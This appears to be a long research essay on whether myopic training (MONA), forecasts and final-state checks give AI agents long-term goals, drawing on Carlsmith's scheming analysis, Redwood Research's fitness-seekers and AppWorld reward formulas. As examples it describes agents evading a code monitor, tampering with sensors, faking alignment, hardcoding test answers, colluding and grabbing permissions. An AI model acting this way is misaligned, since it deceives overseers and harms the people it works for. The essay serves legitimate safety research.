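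Heath's best run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the zero hacking rate may be due to weak training rather than safe approval. Longer training could bring back the intended behaviour, the hacking, or both.

Even a better result here would not test the harder case of reward hacks that nobody has thought of, which a real overseer would also have to deal with. One of the two classifiers predicts reward hacking, so somebody had already identified the hack and labelled examples of it.

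### Does approving long-term plans bring long-term incentives back?

*MONA* cites a sceptic, the researcher Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training in 2020. Ngo's argument starts from a piece of algebra. Let $M(s,a)$ be any approval function. A designer can turn it into a reward function for an agent with a long horizon:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

The subtraction removes the part of the approval that later rewards will supply. For example, suppose an action has an approval of 8, the best action after it has an approval of 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The reward for the first action is then 8 − 9 = −1. Over a long horizon, the discounted later rewards add 9, so the action's total value is again 8. An agent trained on $M$ one step at a time therefore has the same best policy as an agent trained on $R$ over a long horizon.

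To train a capable agent, the overseer must approve of actions that help to reach good outcomes. Gaining power helps to reach them, so an accurate overseer will approve of it. If this is right, optimising one step at a time is not what makes an agent safe. A theorem in *MONA* supports this part of the argument. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best long-horizon policy, a MONA agent learns a policy that is optimal over the long horizon. The paper presents this as good news, because myopic training need not reduce performance. But with a reward that favours power, the agent would also seek power.

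Defenders of approval reply that people's mistakes matter more than what is possible in principle. A small mistake in a reward function can be disastrous because a long-horizon agent will seek out states where the mistake increases its reward, while a small mistake in approval usually just leads to a bad action. People also judge many actions without calculating their consequences. For example, an engineer who sees an agent grant itself permissions would probably object because nobody authorised it, however useful the permissions might be later.

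Ngo's side has an answer to this. An overseer who notices the permissions could equally well subtract something from an ordinary reward.

The two methods differ when the overseer does not notice or understand what the agent is doing. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends out malicious code while a monitor scans its messages. Ordinary training against the monitor could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the attack then succeeds and earns a reward. MONA does not reward the compression unless it looks useful to the overseer, and this holds even if the overseer has never thought of the trick. The best argument for forecasts seems to be that they reward a gain only if somebody approves of it, whereas outcome-based training rewards any gain that nobody objects to.

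Manipulation is a harder problem. An agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to fill the later paragraphs with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If imagining the propaganda sways the overseer, the opening paragraph gets more approval and training reinforces the plan. An overseer who forecast more vaguely would be harder to sway, but could not supervise work that depends on details, such as building a rocket.

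If the overseer forecasts how they would finish the book themselves, they never have to imagine the agent's version. But the agent can then only learn to start books the overseer knows how to finish.

That drawback is a large part of Ngo's argument. Judging a move in advance is much harder than recognising a win. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move in the second game that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, since no overseer would have approved of it.

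An overseer who waits until the end of the game to approve of each move separately recreates outcome-based training. If the agent has misled the overseer about the final position, every move that led there gets extra approval.

A better reply is that overseers can be stronger than the agents they train, since they can take more time, work in teams and use AI assistants. Under MONA, the agent can also improve somewhat on its overseer. Suppose the approval is the value of the next state if an expert took over. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained agent then does at least as well as the expert, because it chooses the best next step at every point instead of copying the expert.

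Camera Dropbox provides slight evidence against the sceptics about tampering. In it, an ordinary agent with no prior intentions learned to disable a sensor by trial and error. Ngo had accepted that a long-horizon agent would seek out states in which it could raise its own reward and that a myopic agent would not. But Ngo thought an agent was very unlikely to discover such tampering through random exploration, and would do it only if it already wanted to. However, Camera Dropbox uses a grid of 16 cells, which makes tampering far easier to discover than it would be in a real training system.

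Both sides accept that an agent trained one step at a time may still think further ahead. It may need to think about the future to predict an overseer's view of it, and Carlsmith thinks goals that extend beyond the episode are more likely when developers use short episodes to try to produce long-term optimisation.

### How an overseer would score QUICK and EXPAND

Suppose the overseer reviews the whole repair of the payment service as one step. Each option's score is its reward in the episode plus the value the overseer expects from its lasting effects.

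| The overseer's forecast | QUICK | CAREFUL | EXPAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the fault and gives no credit for the permissions | −26 | 8 | 7 |
| Expects the fault and gives full credit for the permissions | −26 | 8 | 25 |
| Expects the fault and counts the permissions as a cost of 1 per period | −26 | 8 | −2 |
| Does not expect the fault and gives no credit for the permissions | 10 | 8 | 7 |

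An overseer who forecasts how well their own plan will go would probably produce the first row. CAREFUL wins there because the overseer would have to live with the fault but have no use for the agent's permissions. An overseer who forecasts how well the agent will do from here could easily produce the second row, because the permissions really would help the agent. This is a numerical example of Ngo's objection, and EXPAND wins as it does with an accurate bootstrapped estimate.

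The third row leaves more room for error. Even if the permissions sped up the repair and EXPAND earned 9 during the episode, its total would be 0. But this works only if the overseer notices that the agent kept the permissions.

A rough forecast of the fault is enough. QUICK scores below CAREFUL whenever the overseer puts the chance of the fault above 1 in 18, because the expected loss is then greater than 2. Credit for the permissions has to be much more limited, since EXPAND beats CAREFUL if the overseer credits it with more than one eighteenth of what they are worth. An overseer for this task should therefore suspect harm readily and be very reluctant to reward new abilities.

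In the last row, the overseer suspects nothing, and QUICK scores highest. Forecasts give no protection against harm that the overseer cannot foresee. A MONA agent has no incentive to seek such harm, but it will cause it if the same action brings a slightly higher immediate reward. Outcome-based training would eventually catch the fault if somebody monitored the service for long enough and traced the damage to the repair that caused it.

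MONA can be worse than ordinary training on short episodes when the overseer does not expect a fault. An ordinary agent can learn from the damage if it lowers reward later in the same episode, but MONA does not use later rewards to train earlier actions, so the loss does not discourage the action that caused it.

A designer could try to combine the two by rewarding the benefits the overseer forecasts and penalizing the harms that are observed. The agent would get no credit for gains the overseer hadn't foreseen, and would still be penalized for unexpected damage. But it would have a reason to hide the damage, as the agent in Camera Dropbox hid the second box.

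The overseer can also learn from past faults and withhold approval the next time an agent switches off the same component. This is safer if people work out why the fault happened and apply the lesson to new cases. If a program instead adjusts the approval to match the outcomes the agent produced, the agent is again learning from outcomes, but more slowly. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time and to keep MONA for more capable ones, or for cases where even a rare hidden failure would be unacceptable.

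## Does valuing the state after an episode give an AI system goals beyond the episode?

An overseer rewards an agent now based on a forecast of what will happen after the episode ends. The agent may learn only to please the overseer, or it may also come to care about those later events. An AI system that cares about the future has a reason to protect its influence over the future, possibly from the people who train it.

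### What scheming requires

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it tries to earn reward in training because this will help it, or other AIs, gain power later. An AI that simply wants reward could behave the same way during training, so good performance doesn't reveal which of the two a developer has. Scheming requires three things:

- The model has situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is in training and roughly what training rewards.
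- It has a beyond-episode goal, so it cares about what happens after the episode.
- It believes that earning reward now will serve that goal by giving it or other AIs more power.

Carlsmith considered a goal-directed, situationally aware model that was somewhat better than humans and had been trained on long real-world tasks with the standard methods of 2023. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that such a model would perform well largely for this reason, and thought that training on shorter tasks might reduce the risk.

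### Why short episodes give no direct pressure to scheme

The argument for short episodes has four premises:

1. A schemer needs a goal about what happens after the episode.
2. Training changes the model only in response to what happens during the episode.
3. Two models that act alike during the episode get the same reward, whatever they want to happen later. A model that ignores the later future therefore loses nothing.
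4. A model that gives up reward during the episode for some later benefit scores lower, and training pushes it away from doing so.

If these premises are all true, training puts no direct pressure on a model to scheme and some pressure on it not to have long-term goals. Carlsmith illustrates the fourth with a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. If it spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it gets a low score, even if the letter makes an eventual solution more likely.

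But such a goal can arise without direct pressure from training. The goal "solve this problem" has no time limit, and teaching a model to stop caring after five minutes may take extra work. A model may also measure time in simulated steps or words of text, which needn't match calendar time. Or it may start with a messy mix of impulses, reflect on them and settle on a long-term aim.

The fourth premise also fails for a model that is already scheming, because it earns full reward and so gives up no reward by scheming. Carlsmith considers whether training could create such a model. Suppose a model has a short-term curiosity that distracts it from its task. If the curiosity extended far into the future, the model might work hard now to be free to explore later, and its score would rise. Carlsmith doesn't rule this out but is sceptical, because training makes tiny changes that each have to improve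 the score, and a slightly longer-lasting curiosity might not improve it.

Developers can test a model for long-term goals before it understands its situation. In Carlsmith's example, they offer a model that collects gold coins the chance to give up some coins now for more after the episode, and train it not to accept. A model that already understands its situation may decline the trade just to look harmless. This training is harder to use if the designer values the final state, because the designer then wants the model to accept some such trades, such as giving up 2 points to avoid leaving a fault.

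### Two meanings of "episode"

The second premise depends on what counts as an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes the incentivized episode from the intuitive episode. The incentivized episode is the time span whose actual consequences can affect the training updates. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, but it may be much shorter. The intuitive episode is whatever unit developers choose to call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation.

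The two often match, but developers can't assume that they do. For example, standard language model training rewards computation at one word that helps to predict later ones. A developer who called each predicted word an episode would therefore be wrong to conclude that training never rewards the model for thinking further ahead.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms stay within the intended boundary. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which it cooperates or defects at each step, and its reward depends on both its current action and its previous one.

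| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The discount factor was zero, so each step was meant to be its own episode, and an algorithm passed the test if its agent learned to defect.

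REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, almost always passed. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that this is because the updates compare actions within an episode and give the agent no credit for starting in a good position, but wondered whether this would still hold if the agent didn't know which position it was in. A good starting position might then make whatever the agent did look unexpectedly successful. The agent in this game can't see its previous action, and REINFORCE still taught it to defect, which is somewhat reassuring.

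Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains a group of agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large groups often learned to cooperate, even though the updates to each agent still ignored future reward. Selection favoured agents that had cooperated earlier and were now collecting the benefit. Cooperation appeared even when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues think this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, so cooperating agents tend to have high reward.

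Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, failed in three of five runs without any such selection. In those runs the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent takes its preferred action 95% of the time and has spent equal time preferring each action. Then most of its cooperation follows cooperation, and most of its defection follows defection. The average reward is about −0.10 for cooperating and −0.41 for defecting. Cooperating therefore looks better, even though defecting would have earned 0.5 more at every step.

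Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to the level without population-based training, though cooperation still reached 20% in small groups with very frequent selection. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had increased the drift in users' interests.

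A leak across episodes could make the payment agent more careful, but it could also make the agent seek power. Suppose each agent repairs two outages in a row, choosing the same option both times and starting the second repair in the state it left after the first. If selection depends only on reward in the second episode, QUICK scores 10 − 4 = 6, CAREFUL scores 8 and EXPAND scores 7 + 2 = 9. Selection therefore favours EXPAND, the agent that kept the permissions, even though the designer never added a terminal value.

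### Which terminal values lengthen the episode?

Carlsmith counts only actual consequences when measuring the incentivized episode. Suppose a model acts at time 1 and its action produces gold coins at time 5. If the training update comes at time 6 and depends on the number of coins, the episode extends to time 5. But if a person predicts the number of coins at time 2 and the update at time 3 depends on that prediction, Carlsmith does not count the coins as part of the episode. He acknowledges that the two updates would be identical if the prediction were perfect, and notes that predictions are one way to train a model to plan far ahead using short episodes.

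The next table applies this rule to the main ways of valuing a final state.

| Source of the terminal value | What the update depends on | Incentivized episode |
|---|---|---|
| Check when the episode ends | The state at that moment | Unchanged |
| Measurement one month later | What happened during the month | One month longer |
| Overseer's forecast | A prediction | Unchanged |
| Bootstrapped estimate, with a full reset after each episode | A prediction learned from other episodes | Unchanged |
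| Bootstrapped estimate, in a world that carries on | A prediction that the agent's own lasting effects help to shape | Probably longer |

A check at the end of the episode is the most contained of these. If a program finds that the payment component is still switched off, QUICK loses reward within the episode and doesn't need to care about what happens later. A capped penalty is equally contained if the designer computes it from the final state alone.

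If reward depends on a measurement taken a month later, a model that wants reward has a reason to influence anything that could affect the result in the meantime, including the people who take the measurement. Carlsmith notes that reward-seeking models look more like schemers as episodes get longer, because they have a reason to support any attempt to seize the reward process that would get them reward before the episode ends. But even a month-long episode doesn't directly pressure a model to care about the distant future.

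Forecasts are harder to classify. Using them doesn't lengthen the episode by Carlsmith's definition, but a model may earn the most reward by caring about the outcomes the overseer forecasts.

### Does rewarding forecasts create long-term goals?

Carlsmith expects developers to be tempted by this kind of training. A company that wants an AI to maximise its profit over a year can't wait a year after every attempt, so it may reward short-term behaviour that looks likely to lead to profit. If the model comes to care about the profit itself, the developers have deliberately given it a beyond-episode goal.

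Carlsmith is concerned partly because such training makes the model practise predicting distant consequences and paying attention to them, and the model may come to value some of them. How far ahead it looks depends on how far ahead the evaluators look, not on the length of the episode.

Carlsmith also thinks that forecasts are a noisier signal than outcomes. An evaluator may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also harm other people. Measuring the results after three years could show whether it did. Training on forecasts may therefore reward several long-term goals equally, including some that the developer would reject. In the payment service example, an overseer might approve a repair because it should keep the service sound, without being able to tell whether the model's goal is to keep the service sound or to be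 in charge of it.

One reason for optimism is that a model pursuing the intended goal will score as well as any other if the evaluator is very accurate and hard to manipulate. Such a model gains little by thinking about how to please the evaluator. Carlsmith compares the model to an employee whose manager judges work so well that the best way to get a good review is to do the job.

#### An objection to the definition

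A comment on Carlsmith's post argues that the concept of an incentivized episode is confused, because we can know by definition which events cause the training updates, but not what those updates encourage the model to care about. The commenter suggests calling the period the "incentivizing episode" instead.

The commenter imagines developers who can read a model's internal activity well enough to detect concern about events after some time $t$, and who reward that concern. The reward depends only on things that happen before $t$. But the developers designed this training to make the model care about what happens later, so it would be odd to say that it doesn't directly push the model to do so. The commenter adds that less obvious cases might exist, and that calling the pressure indirect doesn't make it weaker. Similarly, someone who keeps $x$ small also keeps $x^2$ small, whichever one they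 meant to control.

This objection seems right about forecasts, which are a less extreme version of the same example. Carlsmith partly agrees, writing that when a longer-term goal earns more reward, it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to use the word "episode". But it matters in practice, because a developer can't conclude from the length of an episode alone that training doesn't encourage long-term goals. They also have to ask whether a model that cared about the future would score higher during the episode. The commenter allows that the correction may change Carlsmith's conclusions only slightly if such pressure is rare.

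### One reward, several possible goals

Even if developers know exactly what they reward, they don't know what the model will come to want. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* distinguishes getting a lot of reward from seeking it. In its example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza seeks reward only if it would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

Suppose the payment agent learns to choose CAREFUL because its training includes a check of the service when the episode ends. At least four goals would explain this behaviour.

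| What the model wants | If it could fool the check | If someone else later threatens the service |
|---|---|---|
| To pass the check | Leaves the fault and hides it | Does nothing |
| To do its own work without causing damage | Repairs the component properly | Does nothing |
| To keep this service intact | Repairs the component properly | Tries to stop them |
| To make the long-run future go well | Repairs it, unless some larger aim conflicts | Depends on what it thinks is best overall |

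All four earn the same reward as long as the check is accurate and the episode ends before anyone else interferes. Only the last two are beyond-episode goals. The second, which has standards for its own conduct rather than a preferred future, seems the best for a designer. It resembles one of Carlsmith's examples, a model that cares whether its answer is honest but not what the answer later causes.

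A model could also want to pass the check for different reasons. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it adapts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect another objective, for example by avoiding changes to itself. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) lists as unresolved whether reward-seeking makes models harder to align. It identifies the strongest case for concern as a model that pleases its overseers now to accomplish something later.

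### The button that costs the next episode

The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a simple test of whether an agent cares about what happens after the episode. The agent can press a button that adds 1 to its reward in this episode and subtracts 10 from its reward in the next. An agent that always presses gets 1 − 10 = −9 in every episode after the first, and one that never presses gets 0. But pressing always adds 1 to the current episode's return, because no agent can change what happened in the previous episode.

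An agent that cares only about current reward should therefore press the button. The essay treats this as the safe behaviour, because an agent that refrains is giving up reward now for more later, much as a schemer would. Choosing QUICK is like pressing the button, since it earns 2 more than CAREFUL during the episode and does 36 of damage afterwards. But here the company wants the agent to refrain, to prevent side effects, even though the same restraint would alarm a developer worried about scheming.

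A check at the end of the episode removes this conflict. If the check subtracts 10 for pressing the button, pressing is worth −9 within the episode, so even an agent that doesn't care about the next episode won't press it. Any deduction above 1 has the same effect. But the developer can then no longer tell from the agent's restraint whether it cares about the future.

To find out, the developer could add another button that does similar later damage but isn't covered by the check. A model whose only goal is to pass the check would press it. If a model refrains, its goals extend beyond what the check rewards. It's unclear whether the developer should train against this, because the same goals might stop the model from causing damage that nobody thought to check for. A more useful test might let the model give something up to stop someone else from pressing a button. A model that only avoids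 causing damage itself would have no reason to do this, but one that aims to control the outcome might.

Restraint is also imperfect evidence when there is no check. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes several ways in which an agent that values only the current episode might still refrain:

- It may reason that earlier versions of itself think as it does, so if it refrains, they probably refrained too. It then expects 0 instead of −9.
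- It may not know which episode it is in. Suppose pressing costs 10 in every episode after the thousandth. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that point, pressing has an expected cost above 1, so it refrains.
- Its goal may simply be not to press the button in this episode.

The last case is the most relevant to terminal values, because it shows that an agent can reliably avoid damage without caring about the future. The reasoning about earlier versions is probably less worrying with ordinary training. According to a comment on the essay, algorithms like REINFORCE push reward-seeking agents to defect in such situations, while selection among whole agents might favour cooperation, as it did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

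### Models that want to do well in training

Work in 2026 has focused more on models that pursue success in training for its own sake. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that such models are plausible for much the same reasons as schemers but may need less reasoning. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. If that step never changes its behaviour in training, that reasoning may fade and leave a model whose only goal is to do well.

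A fitness-seeker may want reward for the whole episode, or only for its current action, which is the narrower motive that MONA tends to favour. It may instead want developers to choose it for real work, even if this means giving up reward. Redwood Research calls this type an influence-seeker. It is the hardest type to tell from a schemer, because it has a reason to hide anything that might stop developers from deploying it.

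The danger from a reward-seeking model depends partly on how long it thinks its episode lasts. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, even if those actions occur in different conversations. A late measurement can therefore make an episode include more agents' actions as well as last longer. If a company scores ten agents together on the state of its payment service at the end of the year, they share one reward and have a reason to help each other raise it, honestly or not. Checking each agent's work separately would give them less reason to cooperate against the company.

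Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) reports that current models often behave in ways that resemble fitness-seeking, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or playing down problems in their work. It argues that fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in several ways. They often want things that take few resources to provide, they have less reason to cooperate with one another, and developers will probably notice their misbehaviour at first. But it predicts that they will become very dangerous if they are far more capable than people.

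Redwood Research also considers using long-term measurements as rewards, which could make a fitness-seeker do better work on questions that take months to resolve. But these rewards might also make the model responsive to long-term promises from people other than its developers, and the model could do more harm if it found a way to game the measurement. Redwood Research therefore recommends that such rewards not make up most of a model's incentives.

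Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (April 2026) describes an alternative that gets long-term answers through a chain of short-term rewards. Suppose a company wants to know whether a repair will last three months. The model first predicts what it will forecast a month later, and that later forecast determines its reward. It does the same the next month, and the real outcome determines the reward for its final forecast. Each reward arrives within a month of its forecast.

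This has the same structure as bootstrapping. The method is meant for a model that optimizes only for its next reward. If the model optimized for the whole chain, it could make all its forecasts agree with each other and try to influence the one real outcome at the end.

A model that starts with short-term motives may not keep them. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one copy of a model might adopt an ambitious goal during a difficult task and pass it to other copies through shared memory or messages. Long-term goals may spread more easily this way, because a model motivated only by its current reward has little reason to pass that motive on. Redwood Research presents the analysis as speculative and proposes experiments to test whether people who control only a small share of a model's actions can cause a safety failure elsewhere.

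### Is an aversion to leaving damage enough for scheming?

If training does give a model a mild, lasting dislike of damage, and the model cares about damage no matter when it occurs, then the model has a beyond-episode goal. But Carlsmith points out that such a goal isn't sufficient for scheming. Seeking power has downsides and may fail. The less additional power would advance the goal, the smaller a scheme's downsides and the better its chances must be for it to be worthwhile.

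In the hazard variant of the payment example, an unrelated program will do 27 of damage unless someone blocks it. Suppose a model cares about this damage as much as the company does, and pretending to share its developers' aims would give it a 1% chance of being able to block the program later. Pretending is then worth 0.27 to the model, so it would scheme if it lost less than that by pretending, and not otherwise.

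A model that dislikes damage may well give up little by hiding its longer-term aims, because it already does careful work. Carlsmith notes that modest goals can be enough for scheming when a model would behave almost the same way in training anyway. Carlsmith also argues that a model has less to lose by scheming if it can get little of what it wants during the episode. This partly applies here, because the model can leave the service in good condition but can't make sure it stays that way.

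The incentive disappears if the model cares only about damage it causes itself, which is what a capped penalty rewards. It then gains nothing by blocking the hazard, so it has no reason to scheme, even if scheming would take little effort or risk. Future training could be an exception, because a model that expects developers to make it careless might count the damage it would do later as its own and try to prevent the change.

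Mixed motives make the risk harder to judge. Redwood Research considers a fitness-seeker that also has a weak desire for long-term power. Developers would probably still notice its misbehaviour in tests that offer high reward for misbehaving, because the immediate reward would outweigh its desire for power. But it might secretly undermine the safety of future models where doing so would lose it almost no reward. Its desire for long-term power could also grow stronger if it reflected on its goals.

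A weak motive can have good effects in the same way. Redwood Research suggests that a fitness-seeker with some good values might act on them once it believes that training is over and nobody will modify it. A dislike of causing damage could then make it more careful when care is no longer checked or rewarded. Whether this motive makes the model safer than it would be without it probably depends on whether the model has learned to avoid causing damage itself or to prevent damage by anyone.

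## How do checks on the final state become a training reward for tool-using language models?

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as functions that send an email, cancel an order or edit a file. A program called a verifier often checks whether the run succeeded. Its result is also a convenient training reward, because it is available as soon as the run ends and needs no human judge. If the verifier checks for changes that nobody asked for, the reward puts a value on the state the agent leaves behind.

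### Comparing the software before and after

The verifier saves a copy of the software's data before the run, lets the agent act, and then lists every difference between the saved copy and the final data. Call this list $\Delta$. Let $E$ be the changes the task requires and $A$ the changes it allows, which include $E$. An all-or-nothing check then gives the final state the terminal value

$$F(s_T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } E \subseteq \Delta \text{ and } \Delta \subseteq A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

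The postcondition $E \subseteq \Delta$ means that everything the task asked for has happened. The frame condition $\Delta \subseteq A$ means that nothing outside the allowed set $A$ has changed. This set must include the harmless changes that the software makes by itself, such as a new line in a log.

In the payment example, the company could require a working service and allow no other change. QUICK then fails because a component is still switched off, and EXPAND fails because the agent's permissions have changed. Only CAREFUL passes, and nobody has to estimate the harm from the fault or the value of the permissions. But the saved copy must include both the service's settings and the permission records. If it leaves out the permission records, EXPAND also passes.

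The check compares the final state with a baseline, which is the starting state plus the expected changes. In a simulator where only the agent acts, this works as well as comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But if an email could arrive during the run, it would count as an unlisted change, and the agent would have an interference incentive to block it.

A frame condition is stricter than a capped penalty because it treats any unrequested change as a failure, even an improvement. Attainable utility preservation similarly penalizes new abilities. The agent gains nothing from extra power it still holds at the end, and it loses its reward if that power appears in the data. If the agent takes power and gives it back before the end, the verifier finds no difference.

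### AppWorld and the first method trained on it

Much of the research on this kind of reward uses AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. *ProST* (2025) describes AppWorld as having nine apps, including versions of Gmail, Amazon, Spotify and the payment app Venmo, and 750 tasks drawn from 250 scenarios. The agent writes and runs Python code that operates the apps, often over dozens of turns. Programs then check the final database against conditions that people wrote for the task.

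These tests are of three kinds, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025). Some check that the agent made the requested changes, some check that it made no others, and some check its answer if the user asked a question. The paper introduced LOOP, a method that trains agents on the share of tests they pass. If a task has $M$ tests, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{pass}_j$$

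where $\text{pass}_j$ is 1 if the run passes test $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. LOOP has the agent attempt each task $K$ times and compares every attempt with the average of the others:

$$\text{advantage}_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} R_j$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. The method therefore doesn't need a separate network to estimate values.

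AppWorld's official score is stricter than this reward because it counts a task as complete only if the run passes every test. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the share of tests passed as the training reward and the all-or-nothing score for evaluation. An agent that does the job but also breaks something can therefore earn most of the reward in training and score zero in evaluation.

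### The price of deleting a contact

An invented task shows how much the choice of formula matters. A user asks the agent to send payment requests to three flatmates. One flatmate appears twice in the contact list, so the agent's program finds two matches and stops with an error. The agent can check which entry is right, or delete one and run the program again.

Four tests check the run, one for each request and one for unrequested changes. The last column of the table instead shows the share of requests sent, minus 0.5 for each unrequested change.

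| Run | All-or-nothing | Share of tests passed | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends all three, changes nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends all three, deletes a contact | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Sends none, changes nothing | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sends none, deletes a contact | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Suppose deleting the entry always gets the requests sent, while investigating gets them sent with probability $p$ and otherwise sends none. Under the all-or-nothing reward, investigating earns $p$ on average and deleting earns 0, so deleting never earns more. Under partial credit, investigating earns $0.25 + 0.75p$ on average, and deleting earns more whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. The weighted penalty lowers this threshold to one half. Raising the penalty to 1 would remove the incentive to delete, since a run with a deletion would then earn at most 0.

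With partial credit, testing the requested work more thoroughly reduces the share of the reward lost for doing damage. If nine tests cover the requests (say the recipient, amount and message of each) and still only one covers unrequested changes, deleting the contact raises the expected reward whenever $p$ is below eight-ninths. Deleting the whole contact list would also lose no more reward than deleting one entry, because both fail the same test.

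The all-or-nothing reward has a different weakness, which the last two rows show. An agent that can't complete the task, or has already done damage it can't undo, scores 0 whatever it does next, so it has no reason to avoid doing damage. Both of the other formulas give a higher reward for failing without damage than for failing with it.

What the agent learns from an attempt also depends on its other attempts. Suppose LOOP compares four attempts, of which one succeeds cleanly, two delete the contact and send the requests, and one fails cleanly. With partial credit, each deletion has an advantage of $0.75 - 0.67 = 0.08$, so training makes it slightly more likely. With all-or-nothing rewards, its advantage is −0.33, so training makes it less likely. If instead one attempt deletes the contact and three fail cleanly, partial credit gives the deletion an advantage of 0.5. All-or-nothing rewards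 give every attempt an advantage of 0, so training makes the deletion neither more nor less likely.

### Can agents learn from all-or-nothing rewards?

The main objection to all-or-nothing rewards has been that they are too rare to learn from. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, answer it by having the agent attempt each task many more times. Their method, CANOPY, also compares attempts at the same task, and it learns something only if the group contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ is mixed in this way is

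$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

A model with a 5% success rate on a hard task has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, the most used in the earlier studies the paper cites, and an 81% chance in 32. Training therefore used 32 attempts on each of 90 tasks at each of 90 training steps, or about 259,000 runs in total.

The resulting agent, based on the fairly small open model Qwen3-14B, topped AppWorld's public leaderboard in February 2026. The table compares it with other reinforcement learning methods, all of which started from a 32-billion-parameter model. The first test set has 168 tasks. The second has 417 and includes apps the agent never saw in training.

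| Method | What it adds to the tests, or changes | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | Gives credit for the share of tests passed | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| SALT | Divides credit among the steps of a run | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| GVPO | Uses signals from how the code ran | 72.6% | 49.4% |
| SAGE | Rewards the use of a library of learned skills | 72.0% | 50.1% |
| CANOPY | Gives credit only if every test passes | 86.9% | 67.6% |

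The methods differ in their base models and in how their developers ran them, so the table can't show which reward is best. Pu and colleagues' variations on CANOPY, each trained once, allow a better comparison. Rewarding the share of tests passed lowered the completion rate by 1.8 points from an average of 79.5%, while cutting the attempts per task from 32 to eight lowered it by 16.4 points. Partial credit thus seems unnecessary if the developer can run enough attempts per task, and it may do slight harm. But a 1.8-point drop in one run could easily be due to chance, and the completion rate doesn't distinguish failing to finish a task from causing damage.

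CANOPY scores a run 0 if it ends because the agent's code got stuck in a loop or used up its memory. If the server fails for a reason the agent did not cause, CANOPY discards the run, because a 0 would teach the agent to avoid whatever it happened to be doing.

### When the final state is not enough

Hand-written tests are slow to produce, so other developers derive the expected final state from an example run. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, describe an automated system that built 85 simulated services with 842 tools in total. For each training task, a language model makes several attempts, and the system keeps the best one and removes its redundant steps. The database at the end of that run becomes the expected state, so the agent also has to reproduce any unnecessary change that the filtering misses.

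Xu and colleagues do not rely on the final state alone. Their reward is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the agent's tool calls match those of the example run. $R_{\text{state}}$ measures whether both runs end with equivalent databases, and $P_{\text{length}}$ measures how far the agent's number of calls exceeded what was necessary. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how much each part counts (this $\gamma$ is not a discount factor).

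A task can have many correct solutions, so requiring an exact match of the agent's calls would be too strict. An agent may look up two independent facts in either order, or ask for 10 search results instead of 20. Checking only the final database would be too lenient, because looking something up doesn't change it. If a user only wants to know when a parcel will arrive, an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct final state.

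Of five values of $\alpha$ tested on a standard set of tool-calling problems, the one that weighted the two measures equally gave the best accuracy, 41.4%. Using either measure alone gave worse results, so the final state adds useful information even when the designer already has an example to copy.

But mixing the two measures weakens the frame condition. Suppose there is no length penalty and $R_{\text{traj}}$ is the share of the agent's calls that match the example. The run that sends three payment requests and deletes a contact has three matching calls out of four, so it earns $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$ even though its final database is wrong. Deleting the contact has a higher expected reward than attempting a clean run if the attempt has less than a 37.5% chance of success and earns nothing when it fails. This threshold is lower than under partial credit but higher than under the all-or-nothing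 reward.

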